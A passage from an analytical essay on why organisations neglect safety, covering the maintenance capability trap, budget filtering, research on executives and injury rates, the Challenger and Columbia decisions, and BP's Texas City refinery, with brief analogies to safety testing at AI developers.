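One general manager led two improvement programmes in the division. The first cut the time needed to make a product from about fifteen days to less than one. The second was meant to speed up product design, but none of the engineers interviewed thought it had materially changed their work. A leader's interest was clearly not enough to make a programme succeed. Cycle times in the factories began to fall almost at once and everyone could see the figures, whereas design projects took so long that people judged the new process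 by anecdote and rumour. This contrast fits the model well, but factories and design offices differ in many other ways, and the interviewees already knew how both programmes had turned out.

In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont was spending 10 to 30 per cent more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its equipment was running less of the time. It taught staff about the trap with a simulation game and moved many plants towards planned maintenance. Repenning and Sterman report that direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 per cent at the plants that adopted the programme and rose by 7 per cent at 23 comparable plants that did not. The plants that volunteered may have had better managers to begin with, but the difference is large.

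The model only partly fits safety. A worn pump eventually slows production, so managers notice that something is wrong. But a corroded relief valve may not affect output until someone needs it, so the savings from neglecting it can look permanent. This would be like staying in month 5 of the table for years.

The trap applies best where the same work protects both output and safety. BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, began using the maintenance game in 1994, and its maintenance costs rose by 30 per cent in the first six months. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents and lost hours fell to a quarter of their former level. At an AI developer, better monitoring might catch both ordinary crashes and dangerous behaviour. But a test for a rare kind of misuse would probably do nothing for the product's reliability, and neglecting it would not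 slow anyone down.

*The Capability Trap* extends the model to public safety and suggests that it helps explain the fatal 2007 collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minneapolis. The example is doubtful because federal investigators attributed the collapse mainly to steel plates that were too thin in the original design, a flaw that routine maintenance would not have fixed.

### How a risk loses its funding without a refusal

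Skipped maintenance still has to be turned into a budget figure, and the executives who approve that figure may never see the work it leaves out. In a study published in 1970, Joseph Bower followed investment decisions through a large, diversified American company and found that they passed through connected stages. People close to the work identify a need and draft a proposal, middle managers decide which proposals to support, and corporate executives approve the result. Ocasio read this as evidence for his own theory, because managers at each level define the situation differently and attend to different issues.

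Suppose a tester at the company selling the office agent wants 100,000 processor-hours to look for rare file deletions. The team leader remembers that large requests failed last year and asks for 50,000. The division head can support five proposals. Four have revenue forecasts, and the fifth is a general item called "quality", which includes the deletion tests and requests 20,000 hours for everything in it. The executives approve all five proposals in full.

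The search for deletions has now lost at least 80 per cent of the compute that the tester thought it needed, though no executive has rejected it. The executives might have given up a week of product work to run the full search, but nobody offered them that choice. An investigator who reads only the minutes of their meeting will see that they approved every request for quality work they received.

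Incentives can affect each of these stages. The division head may have supported the four revenue projects because a bonus depended on them. Holmström and Milgrom cite research by Holmström and Ricart i Costa, which found that a firm's rules for judging investments affect whether cautious managers propose risky projects. So even if the executives never considered the deletion tests, the reason may be how people below them were paid.

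When a department copes on a low budget, leaders can also take that as a reason to keep the budget low. *Green, Simple, and Profitable* (Lyneis and Sterman) examines building maintenance at a large private research university with about 100 maintenance staff. The managers and mechanics knew that replacing equipment before it failed would save money, and the work was not difficult. They still spent almost all their time on emergencies and requests from building users. Senior leaders had kept budgets tight and saw little reason to increase them because the department coped.

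The university had an endowment to invest for the long term and faced few of the short-term pressures that push companies into neglect. This counts against explaining neglect by market competition alone. But the department still had to satisfy the leaders who set its budget and the academics who wanted quick repairs, so incentives inside the organisation may still have contributed.

### Observations that would separate the models

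The models make different predictions about three fairly cheap changes, so a firm could learn which process was at work by making those changes one at a time.

| Change | Sequential attention | Multitask model | Capability trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a weekly safety measure and target, with no effect on pay | Missed targets start a search for remedies | Effort stays with the rewarded task | People see the problem but have no hours to fix it |
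| End the output bonus but keep the daily output target | Output still gets attention first | People do safety work if the employer asks for it | Upkeep stays low until the crew can meet the target without cutting it |
| Provide extra staff hours for one month | The hours go to whichever target the firm is missing | The hours go to the rewarded task | Upkeep may recover briefly, then falls again |

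The first change is hard to interpret because staff may reasonably suspect that a new weekly figure will affect their promotion, even if the firm promises otherwise. A supporter of the multitask model could then attribute any improvement to incentives. A researcher would need to check who won promotion over the next few years, and whether staff expected the figure to affect it.

The third change can also give misleading results if the help is too small. Lyneis and Sterman (2019), in *How to Save a Leaky Ship*, argue that an organisation leaves the trap only if it invests enough, for long enough, to cross the tipping point. If a firm lends its testers ten people for a month and sees no lasting benefit, that does not show that spare capacity is useless.

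Timing can also help identify the cause, and a firm may already have the records to check it. The capability trap predicts that after hours of upkeep fall, output rises, then drops some months later even though people are working as hard as before. The simple multitask model has no such delay. If upkeep falls within weeks of a new bonus, and only among the people who can earn it, pay is the most likely cause. If it falls just as fast among salaried staff with the same daily output target but no bonus, the firm should look first at the target.

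## Whether leaders' attention changes safety results

Experiments on senior managers are rare. For Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026), RAND Europe searched a decade of research on senior managers and workplace safety and found 80 relevant studies, only one of them a randomised trial. Most of the others compare firms whose leaders differ, so their reliability depends on how well they measure the leaders.

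### Measuring what leaders attend to

A diary is the most direct measure of executives' attention. For *How CEOs Manage Time* (2018), Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria had the assistants of 27 chief executives of large companies record their bosses' activities in 15-minute blocks for 13 weeks. Meetings took up 72 per cent of the executives' working time. But a diary can show only that an executive attended a two-hour factory review, not whether the review included an hour on safety or none. A sample of 27 people is also far too small to relate executives' use of time to accident rates.

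Meeting agendas show how much time was planned for an issue and which other issues were scheduled alongside it. They omit anything people settled beforehand and any hazard that nobody proposed for discussion. Companies also seldom let outsiders see them.

Counting words takes much less work, because a computer can count the words about a subject in thousands of shareholder letters going back decades. But these letters are written for investors, and one may mention safety only because the company has just had a serious safety failure.

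In most studies that include injuries, researchers ask subordinates about their boss, or infer priorities from the boss's career, childhood or share options, rather than using any of the measures above.

### Chief executives and common injuries

Tucker, Ogunfowora and Ehr (2016), in *Safety in the C-Suite*, came closest to testing how a leader's priorities pass down through an organisation. They surveyed 229 senior managers, 1,398 supervisors and 2,714 frontline employees at 54 organisations in Saskatchewan, Canada. Senior managers rated the chief executive's commitment to safety, and supervisors rated senior management's. Frontline employees reported their own injuries and how much their supervisors supported safety. Higher ratings at each level predicted higher ratings at the next level down, and employees with more supportive supervisors reported fewer injuries. The chief executive's influence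 was therefore indirect. Surveying separate groups made the result more believable, because one group of contented employees could not have produced all of these associations.

"Commitment" in this study covers more than attention. Tucker and Germain (2017), in *New Research*, list the survey's questions about the chief executive, such as whether the executive considers safety when setting production schedules, provides all the necessary equipment and gives safety staff enough power. A high score could therefore reflect money and authority as much as interest. The organisations surveyed had between 15 and 3,085 employees, and 43 per cent were in the public sector, so few were probably like a large technology company.

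*Leading to Safety* (Tucker, 2016) reports on the wider project. Across 65 organisations, the correlation between the chief executive's commitment and injuries that kept people off work was −0.33, so differences in commitment accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in these injuries. For injuries that cost no working time, the correlation was −0.13, too weak to distinguish from zero. Across a set of 102 organisations, commitment had no significant relationship with minor injuries either, which surprised Tucker.

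Tucker also had two surveys from 31 organisations, taken about a year apart. Commitment in the first year correlated at −0.35 with lost-time injuries in the second, which was not significant by the usual standard in such a small sample. Even a stronger correlation would not have established the direction of cause, because organisations with few injuries one year tend to have few the next, and the analysis did not adjust for that. The participants were also volunteers. In the second round, 70 per cent of the chief executives who answered led organisations that had signed a provincial safety charter. When the researchers posted invitations to about 1,000 employers outside the charter, around 1 per cent responded.

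Among the 54 organisations, those that included safety in senior managers' performance reviews had strong support for safety from top management, even when the chief executive was rated poorly for ethical leadership. Tucker thought that such reviews focus executives' attention on safety. But the reviews can also affect pay and promotion, so incentives explain the result just as well.

Much larger samples come from the injury records that American employers sent to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. In *Leading safely*, Zhang, Molchanov and colleagues (2025) matched 64,530 annual workplace records from 2002 to 2011 with the career histories of the firms' chief executives. They scored each executive on how many positions, firms and industries they had worked in, and on whether they had previously run another company or worked for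 a conglomerate. They classed those above the median as generalists. Workplaces under generalists had 0.981 fewer injuries and illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers, or 12.72 per cent of the average rate of 7.713.

The score measures the breadth of a chief executive's career, and someone who has worked in five industries may think about safety no more often than someone who has worked in one. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to better hiring decisions, lighter workloads and better information within the firm, all of which a chief executive could achieve without discussing injuries.

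The main comparison is also between different companies. It adjusts for industry, year and finances, but safer companies may prefer to hire generalists. To address this, Zhang and colleagues examined what happened when companies changed chief executives, but they could match only 24 moves to a generalist and 33 moves away from one. The main result is also probably less certain than reported, because the calculation treats every workplace in every year as separate evidence, even though a company with 100 factories has only one chief executive.

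Researchers reported in Claims Journal (2026) that firms whose chief executives grew up amid severe floods, hurricanes or earthquakes had about 24 per cent fewer injuries. A firm's present safety record can't have affected its chief executive's childhood, but a cautious board might favour such a candidate and also insist on better safety. The researchers suggested that early adversity fosters empathy, which has more to do with what leaders value than with what they notice.

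The research on overconfident chief executives is contradictory. In *Safety First! Overconfident CEOs and Reduced Workplace Accidents*, Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues (2018) classed chief executives as overconfident if they held on to share options they could already have exercised at a profit, expecting the price to keep rising. In data from 1992 to 2015, firms with more confident chief executives had fewer accidents. Their explanation was that these executives overestimate the returns on investment, so they buy new machinery when others would make do, which makes their factories safer. The difference in accidents was greatest at firms short of cash or credit, where other executives would have cut spending. It shrank after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened corporate oversight and, according to Banerjee and colleagues, curbed this kind of investment.

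Chen and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Zhang and colleagues, found instead that executives' overconfidence went with worse workplace safety, because of heavier workloads and a weaker safety culture. Both findings could be right, since an overconfident executive may buy better machines and also work people harder, and the balance could differ between samples. Neither finding does much to support the attention-based view. If Banerjee and colleagues are right, accidents fell under leaders who tended to underestimate risk and were not trying to prevent accidents.

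### Attention in letters and annual reports

*Exploring the relationship between strategic attention breadth and performance* (Jancenelle, 2024) used 2,245 annual reports by S&P 500 companies to measure how many strategic issues executives attended to and how evenly. Performance, measured by productivity and Tobin's Q (a company's market value relative to the cost of replacing its assets), improved as attention broadened, up to a point, and then declined. Jancenelle attributes the decline to overload. The result fits Simon's view that attention is limited. But the study did not include accidents, and a company whose breadth of attention was best for performance could still have ignored safety.

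Kim's (2014) doctoral thesis, *Top Management Team Attention To The Threats From Technological Disasters*, comes closer to the subject of rare failures. It covers large American companies in five heavily polluting industries and 24 disasters between 1994 and 2003 that each killed at least 10 people or injured at least 100. Kim examined whether a disaster at one company made top managers elsewhere in the industry attend to environmental issues, and whether their firms then released fewer toxic chemicals. Kim measured attention indirectly, by the share of words about environmental issues in 838 letters to shareholders.

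That share rose by 0.05 after a disaster in the industry, against an average of 0.17, and it rose more at firms with more outside directors. But firms whose letters had more environmental words did not prevent more pollution at its source. They were slightly more likely to recycle or treat chemicals they had already produced, though this result was weak. The thesis's abstract describes attention as a key link between disasters and protective action, but Kim's test of the path from disaster through attention to action found no significant effect. The letters may have been a poor measure of attention, or managers may have written about the problem without changing their factories, and the data can't show which.

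### Pressure from investors and owners

Studies of financial pressure have found effects of similar size, often with better evidence of cause. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel used OSHA's records to compare firms that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts with firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. Injury rates were higher in the first group, where managers had the most to gain from a little extra output or a small cut in spending. The multitask model predicts this result, since investors see earnings but not skipped training. But a forecast just within reach probably dominates managers' attention as well as their calculations.

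Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw, in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), found that injuries increased with debt and with sudden losses of cash flow, and decreased when cash flow unexpectedly improved. These unexpected changes are better evidence of cause than a chief executive's career, because a board does not choose them. Zhang and colleagues make it possible to compare debt with the breadth of the chief executive's career. A typical difference between firms (one standard deviation) was associated with a 5.6 per cent difference in the injury rate for debt and 5.74 per cent for career breadth.

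Money does not fully explain safety results, either. In Zhang and colleagues' own results, companies that held more cash had more injuries, after adjustment for debt and other differences. This could still be consistent with a financial explanation, because firms that struggle to borrow may hoard cash, but it is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that richer firms are safer.

When American states opened their electricity markets to competition, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies that kept the profits from any extra power they generated. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman used records of events such as unplanned shutdowns and fires to compare these reactors with reactors that were not sold, before and after the sales. Safety improved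 at the reactors that changed owners, and their electricity generation increased.

This is strong evidence against the idea that commercial pressure always harms safety, but much weaker evidence against the incentive account. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so the new owners had good reason to prevent the faults that cause unexpected shutdowns. They may also have brought in more experienced managers who attended to different things. The sales changed pay, ownership and management together, so they can't show how much each contributed.

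Lloyd's Register Foundation found mixed evidence that paying executives bonuses for safety improves it, and some sign that firms with such bonuses report a smaller share of their injuries. Underreporting is a concern for the whole field because employers compile most of the injury records that researchers use.

### Which accidents hold an industry's attention

Leaders also learn of accidents at other companies but quickly forget most of them. Hoffman and Ocasio (2001), in *Not All Events Are Attended Equally*, asked why some events keep an industry's attention. They chose four pairs of similar environmental events and counted the articles about each event in newspapers and in *Chemical Week*, a trade magazine for the American chemical industry. The table gives the number of articles in the year after each event.

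| Event | *Chemical Week* | *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|
| *Silent Spring*, a book on the dangers of pesticides (1962) | 10 | 21 |
| *The Limits to Growth*, a book on the exhaustion of resources (1972) | 1 | 14 |
| Cuyahoga River fire (1969) | 0 | 0 |
| Toxic waste at Love Canal (1978) | 10 | 35 |
| *Burmah Agate* oil spill (1979) | 0 | 31 |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill (1989) | 2 | 124 |
| First Earth Day (1970) | 3 | 31 |
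| Earth Day anniversary (1990) | 6 | 33 |

The size of the disasters explains little of this. The two tankers each spilled about 10.7 million gallons of oil. In Cleveland, the Cuyahoga River was so polluted that it caught fire, but the local newspaper treated the fire as an embarrassment for the city and named no company. At Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, the Hooker company was an obvious culprit because it had buried 21,800 tons of chemical waste there. Reporters soon asked what other chemical firms had done with their waste.

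Hoffman and Ocasio concluded that an industry notices an event when outsiders hold the industry responsible or when its own members worry about its image. Attention lasts when the outsiders' account contradicts what the industry believes about itself and the two sides argue over it. Chemical companies saw themselves as scientific and progressive. They could dismiss the students who protested on the first Earth Day as ignorant of science, but a marine biologist had written *Silent Spring*, and other prominent scientists shared her concerns. The argument over the book lasted for months. After Love Canal, *Chemical Week* began a monthly section on waste disposal.

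Hoffman and Ocasio drew their hypotheses from the same eight events they used to illustrate them, so they have not yet tested the hypotheses. They picked four of the events because historians already considered them important. A chemical magazine had an obvious reason to leave coverage of oil spills to the oil industry's press.

The pattern also fits the incentive explanation, because blame can cost an industry money. Love Canal led to the 1980 Superfund law, which taxed chemical companies to pay for cleaning up abandoned waste. An industry has good reason to keep watching an event that might be that expensive. Both explanations raise the same safety concern, which is that an industry may quickly forget a near miss that harms nobody and draws no outside blame, even if it offers the most useful warning of the year.

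### From injuries to disasters

Studies of common injuries find that where leaders visibly put safety first, supervisors tend to do the same and serious injuries tend to be fewer. Some of this is probably cause and effect. The chain of influence in Saskatchewan is plausible, and Lloyd's Register Foundation found similar associations in many countries and industries. But the foundation rated the evidence as only moderate and did not assess the quality of the individual studies. No study described here changed what chief executives attended to while holding pay, budgets and authority constant. The evidence that money and earnings pressure affect injuries is at least as strong.

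Even this finding is hard to extend to disasters, because they are so rare. An average workplace in Zhang and colleagues' sample, with 280 employees, would report about 21 injuries and illnesses a year, enough for a researcher to notice a modest improvement across a few hundred sites. Suppose each company had a 1 per cent risk of a disaster each year, and a better leader reduced that risk by the same 12.72 per cent. If half of the sample's 4,969 annual company records came from companies with better leaders, those companies would have about 22 disasters and the others about 25, a gap that could easily arise by chance. A study would need roughly 90,000 annual records in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

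Individual companies have even less evidence to draw on. CSRA's *Safety in the Boardroom* describes even single deaths and life-altering injuries as too rare for one company to learn from on its own.

The other obstacle, already seen at BP's refineries, is that preventing disasters takes different work from preventing injuries, and more data would not change that. A supervisor who cares about safety can see an unguarded machine and stop the job, but can't see a flaw in a trained model unless someone has paid for tests and sent the results to a person who can act on them.

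Hausman's study of nuclear reactors comes closest in this research to a statistical study of catastrophic risk, but its records cover shutdowns and fires, which are only possible precursors of a meltdown. Researchers have had to rely on investigations of single cases to learn whether leaders' attention matters in an actual disaster. In these investigations, memos, minutes and testimony show who knew of the danger and what they were doing at the time.

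## How warnings lose to the schedule: Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003. Each accident killed seven astronauts. In both cases, engineers had seen problems on earlier flights with the part that later failed, and had measured and recorded the damage. Because NASA had these warnings, investigators could ask what people had done with them.

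### The O-rings before 1986

Workers assembled the shuttle's booster rockets from segments at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup to the first. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traces the problem to a 1977 test in which pressure bent the joint open, though the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had expected pressure to close it. In a 1979 memo, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable", but the investigators found no reply.

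In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint opened, and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required such a system to survive a failure, so headquarters signed a waiver days before a launch. The official who signed it recalled the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things" in the programme. Marshall's managers continued to rely on the second ring in most circumstances.

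The designers had never expected hot gas to touch the rings, but it burned one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. As the damage recurred, Thiokol and Marshall calculated that the gas would erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. A ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in a test, so they accepted the damage with a margin of about 5 per cent. Then, on a flight in April 1985, gas eroded a ring in a nozzle joint by 0.171 inches. That ring had never sealed, and the gas also damaged the one behind it.

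Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, responded with a launch constraint, which required someone to resolve or justify the problem before each flight. He waived it six times in a row before Challenger's final launch. The officials above him who approved launches did not know about the constraint.

The warning about cold also lost detail as it moved up. In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch until then, and soot blew past the first ring in two field joints. Thiokol's 18-page analysis warned that low temperature made this more likely. By the time the review reached headquarters, one chart had replaced the 18 pages. Simon had wanted organisations to condense what they send to busy people, but this chart left out temperature, the condition that mattered a year later.

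Thiokol set up a team to fix the joint, but in October 1985 Robert Ebeling, one of its managers, began a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that only eight to ten engineers were really committed to the work. In Ocasio's model this is a shortage of resources. It left managers with no finished alternative to their familiar answer, which was to accept the damage and fly. In December Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-open problems, and Brian Russell of Thiokol wrote a memo proposing to close the joint problem. He told investigators that he had proposed this, with no fix in place, "because I was asked to do it."

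### The eve of launch

On 27 January 1986 forecasters expected about 22°F (−6°C) overnight at the launch site. The forecast alarmed Thiokol's engineers in Utah, and a telephone conference began at 8.45 that evening. The Rogers Commission lists 34 participants, 16 on Marshall's side and 18 from Thiokol. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight, had authority over the launch, but neither took part in the call, which was the only place anyone discussed the O-rings that night.

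Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, argued that a cold ring would be harder and would seal more slowly, like pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. Marshall officials asked him to quantify the danger, and he could not. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a ring at 75°F. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might keep NASA from flying until April.

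Thiokol's people asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, their senior executive, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives then decided without the engineers, and Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at Marshall, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

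Normally a contractor had to show that its equipment was ready. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund testified. He said he noticed the reversal only days later. In Ocasio's terms, the rules of the game had changed during a phone call without anyone proposing it. The new rule was nearly impossible to satisfy. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, told Boisjoly that a proof that the joints would fail would have been wrong, because five of them held even on Challenger.

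The engineers had better evidence than they used. The managers compared temperatures only for flights on which field-joint rings had suffered damage, and those ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights:

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. That figure overstates the evidence a little, because the investigators chose the line between cold and warm flights after seeing the data. But someone could have made the comparison before the night of the launch, in about an hour and without any new tests.

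Reinartz testified that he decided not to take the matter to Aldrich. But at about 11.30 that night, he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about the booster recovery ships, because high seas had driven them off and NASA might lose some parachutes. They did not mention the O-rings. NASA's written launch criteria required a discussion of the weather in the recovery area but did not cover the temperature of the joints. Mulloy thought the argument about the joints belonged at his own level and was already settled.

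This call is some of the best evidence in either case that attention structures have an effect apart from incentives. On the same night, and with the same reasons to want a launch, the same two men told their superiors about a risk to the parachutes but not about a risk to the crew. An advocate of the incentive account can answer that the men had little to lose by passing on the parachute warning, which was only advisory, while the other warning might have stopped the launch.

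At five in the morning, Mulloy and Reinartz told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that the two sides had resolved it. Lucas was outside the reporting line for launches and told nobody. Aldrich and Moore testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections, as did the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center. The Rogers Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that fully informed officials would have launched. Officials have a strong motive to say they didn't know after an accident, but NASA had postponed the same launch the day before because of a crosswind, so a delay for a contractor's objection was plausible.

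### Drift or gamble

Ten years later, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that Marshall's managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and believed the joint was safe. She called the process the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a known fault because nothing bad has yet come of it. After each safe landing, managers came to see that amount of damage as normal. They then judged the next flight against past flights instead of the original design, which allowed no damage. Feynman had compared this reasoning to Russian roulette.

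Vaughan's other idea, structural secrecy, explains why outsiders did not correct the drift. An organisation's ordinary structure can hide what its members know without anyone meaning to conceal it. Specialists know things that other people cannot easily judge, each layer of review passes up a shorter version, and overseers get their information from the people they oversee. Aldrich gave two examples that fit this idea. Marshall had not classed O-ring damage as an anomaly, so Aldrich's office received no anomaly reports about it. Marshall and headquarters also dealt directly with each other over the money for new casings to test the joint, so Aldrich never saw a purchase that would have alerted him.

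On the rival reading, managers knew the danger and accepted it to keep to the schedule. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the official conclusion was that managers at Marshall and Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. The words in brackets leave open the possibility that managers may have drifted into accepting the danger without recognising it, rather than knowingly gambling. There is evidence that Thiokol had a motive to gamble. Boisjoly had warned his superiors in July 1985 that NASA might give the motor contract to a competitor, and the Rogers Commission found that Thiokol's management reversed its position "in order to accommodate a major customer".

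If managers were gambling deliberately, the gamble was a very bad one. The accident grounded the shuttle for 32 months and cost the country an estimated $12 billion, including a replacement orbiter. Feynman put the chance of failure for shuttles flying in this sort of condition at around 1 per cent. Those figures imply an expected loss of $120 million per launch, in addition to the danger to the crew. Thiokol's first suggestion that evening had been to wait only until noon or the afternoon. Managers would not have borne the financial loss themselves, but their reliance on the second ring over several years looks much more like sincere error than calculation.

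Vaughan's account fits the night before the Challenger launch less well. Thiokol's executives heard their own engineers object in the same room, so no structure hid the objection from them, and the wish to keep a customer probably tipped the decision. Structural secrecy also doesn't explain August 1985 well. Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters the whole history of the O-ring damage that month, but their advice that it was safe to keep flying made that history easy to set aside. The Rogers Commission judged the briefing detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight.

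### Columbia and the February deadline

NASA's design rules prohibited the shuttle's external fuel tank from shedding debris, because parts of the orbiter's heat shield were so delicate that a thumbnail could mark them. But the tank shed insulating foam from the start. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) describes how engineers who had once feared these foam strikes came to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. The board called this change "normalization of deviance," using Vaughan's term.

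In October 2002 a piece of foam about 12 inches long came off the tank's bipod ramp, near the point where the tank joins the orbiter, and hit a booster. NASA had classed every earlier foam loss it knew of from that spot as an in-flight anomaly, which someone had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. This time managers assigned an "action" instead, and its deadline slipped until after the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's. At the review for the first of those flights, the manager of the tank project argued that foam had never been a safety-of-flight issue. NASA's safety office estimated a 99 per cent chance that no foam would come off the same area. The board later found that foam had come off there on seven of the 72 flights with pictures good enough to tell, or about 10 per cent.

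Because the foam was labeled only an action, the rules did not require anyone to discuss it at Columbia's own readiness review, and the documents for that review contain no discussion of it.

A delay over the foam would have been very unwelcome. The International Space Station was late and over budget, and the White House and Congress had in effect put it on probation. NASA had committed to launching Node 2, the component that would complete the station's American core, on 19 February 2004. By the summer of 2002, meeting that date required ten flights in less than 16 months, and by December the schedule had no margin left. The shuttle and station managers briefed NASA's administrator every month, and typically more than half of their slides tracked the days of margin before Node 2. Headquarters also sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the launch date.

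Ocasio's model fits this case closely. People saw the deadline every day, with an exact time attached, while the foam appeared in a hazard report that nobody updated. The screensaver itself may have had little effect, since employees found it amusing and thought the date impossible. The monthly briefings probably mattered more, because days of margin had become one of the main measures superiors used to judge both programmes. This makes the effects of attention and incentives hard to separate. Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure. The workforce disagreed, with one employee saying that "even though you don't want it to affect decision-making, it probably does", and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board sided with the workforce.

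Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003, and 81.9 seconds later foam from the bipod ramp struck its left wing. Photo analysts spotted the strike the next day but could not tell how much damage it had done. Engineers tried three separate ways to get pictures of the wing in orbit. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, ended the effort on 22 January. Taking the pictures would hardly have affected the schedule, though finding a hole might have caused a long delay.

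Ham did pay attention to the foam. At the team's meeting on 21 January, she asked about the argument managers had accepted in October for continuing to fly, and afterwards she emailed the programme manager, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". She had attended the October review without objecting. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, most of her questions concerned the next flight, which would need a better argument before it could launch. She was also that flight's launch integration manager, and the foam counted as an urgent problem only in that job. NASA later gave engineers outside the programme their own technical authority.

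Ham's email fits neither reading well. She knew that the reasoning was poor, so this was more than drift. But she did not apply that knowledge to the shuttle already in orbit, as she would have had to if she were weighing its risk against the schedule. In the terms of Ocasio's later work, she selected the foam for attention and engaged with it as a threat to the next launch date.

### The warnings that came to nothing

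Investigators know which part failed, so every old memo about it looks like a plain warning, but managers had to pick that warning out from the others. On the morning of Challenger's launch, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA it could not assure that the shuttle was safe to fly, because ice on the launch tower might hit the heat shield. The Rogers Commission criticised NASA's response but found that ice had not caused the accident. If it had, Rockwell's warning would be the famous one, and Thiokol's conference might be little known. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also began with a leaning. Its *Report Synopsis* records that the investigators thought a random event unlikely and decided early to look at the wider context.

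Most comparable warnings proved harmless. The Rogers Commission's flight-by-flight list shows heat effects or damage to O-rings in the field or nozzle joints on at least 14 of the 24 flights before the Challenger accident, and all 24 landed safely. Photographs exist for 79 missions and show foam loss on 65. Foam was known to have come off the bipod ramp six times before Columbia's last flight, and none of those losses destroyed a shuttle. These counts cover only the two parts that eventually failed. To judge the managers fairly, we would also need to know how many equally serious warnings concerned parts that never failed, and Mulloy testified that projects handled many problems without telling Aldrich.

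NASA had noticed only four of the six bipod foam losses, too few to show that the foam was safe. Even if each loss had carried a one-in-three chance of destroying the shuttle, there would have been about a 20 per cent chance of four safe landings in a row. Some of the evidence was clear at the time. The design allowed no burned rings and no falling foam, and the ring damage of April 1985 was nearly twice the calculated maximum.

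NASA's response to an earlier debris strike offers a way to judge its handling of Columbia without hindsight. In December 1988, on the second flight after Challenger, debris from a booster struck the shuttle Atlantis. With Challenger fresh in their minds, managers had the crew inspect the damage on the second day of the flight, using a camera on the robot arm. The commander thought the orbiter looked as if someone had fired a shotgun at it. Atlantis landed with 707 dents and a missing tile, and a thick aluminium plate that happened to lie under the gap may have prevented a burn-through. Even after the inspection, the extent of the damage surprised the engineers. In 2003, managers learned of a similar strike on the second day of Columbia's flight but declined to look for damage. The cases are not identical, since Columbia carried no arm and flew under a tighter schedule.

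## BP and Boeing: targets, costs and rare disasters

NASA's managers had discussed the parts that later failed. Leaders at BP and Boeing also heard about safety, but much of what they heard was about worker injuries.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit that makes high-octane ingredients for petrol and pumped far too much liquid into one of its towers. At 1.04 pm the tower held 158 feet of liquid, but the control system showed just under 8. The liquid escaped through relief valves and shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it off, and at 1.20 pm the vapour exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Everyone who died was in or near office trailers close to the stack. Managers knew before the restart that the tower's level transmitter,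 its sight glass and a pressure valve were faulty.

The equipment had been deteriorating for years. Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, had cut maintenance spending heavily during the 1990s. After BP and Amoco merged in 1999, BP's chief executive told its business units to reduce their cash costs by at least 25 per cent from the 1998 level. The head of one refinery considered this unsafe after so many earlier cuts and refused to make the full reduction. Texas City reduced its costs by about 23 per cent. Its managers spent less on inspection staff, training and fire drills, and in one year they cut the capital budget for safe operation and legal compliance by $33 million, or 45 per cent.

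BP's executives received many warnings about the results. In 2002 the new director of its sites around south Houston thought the refinery's equipment was "in complete decline" and ordered a study. The study team counted more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years, warned of a possible "major site incident" and recommended spending another $235 million on maintenance. Executives in London saw the findings. That October, BP's head of refining told the refineries that their finances were in "crisis mode", and a manager at Texas City responded with further cuts, including halting new training courses.

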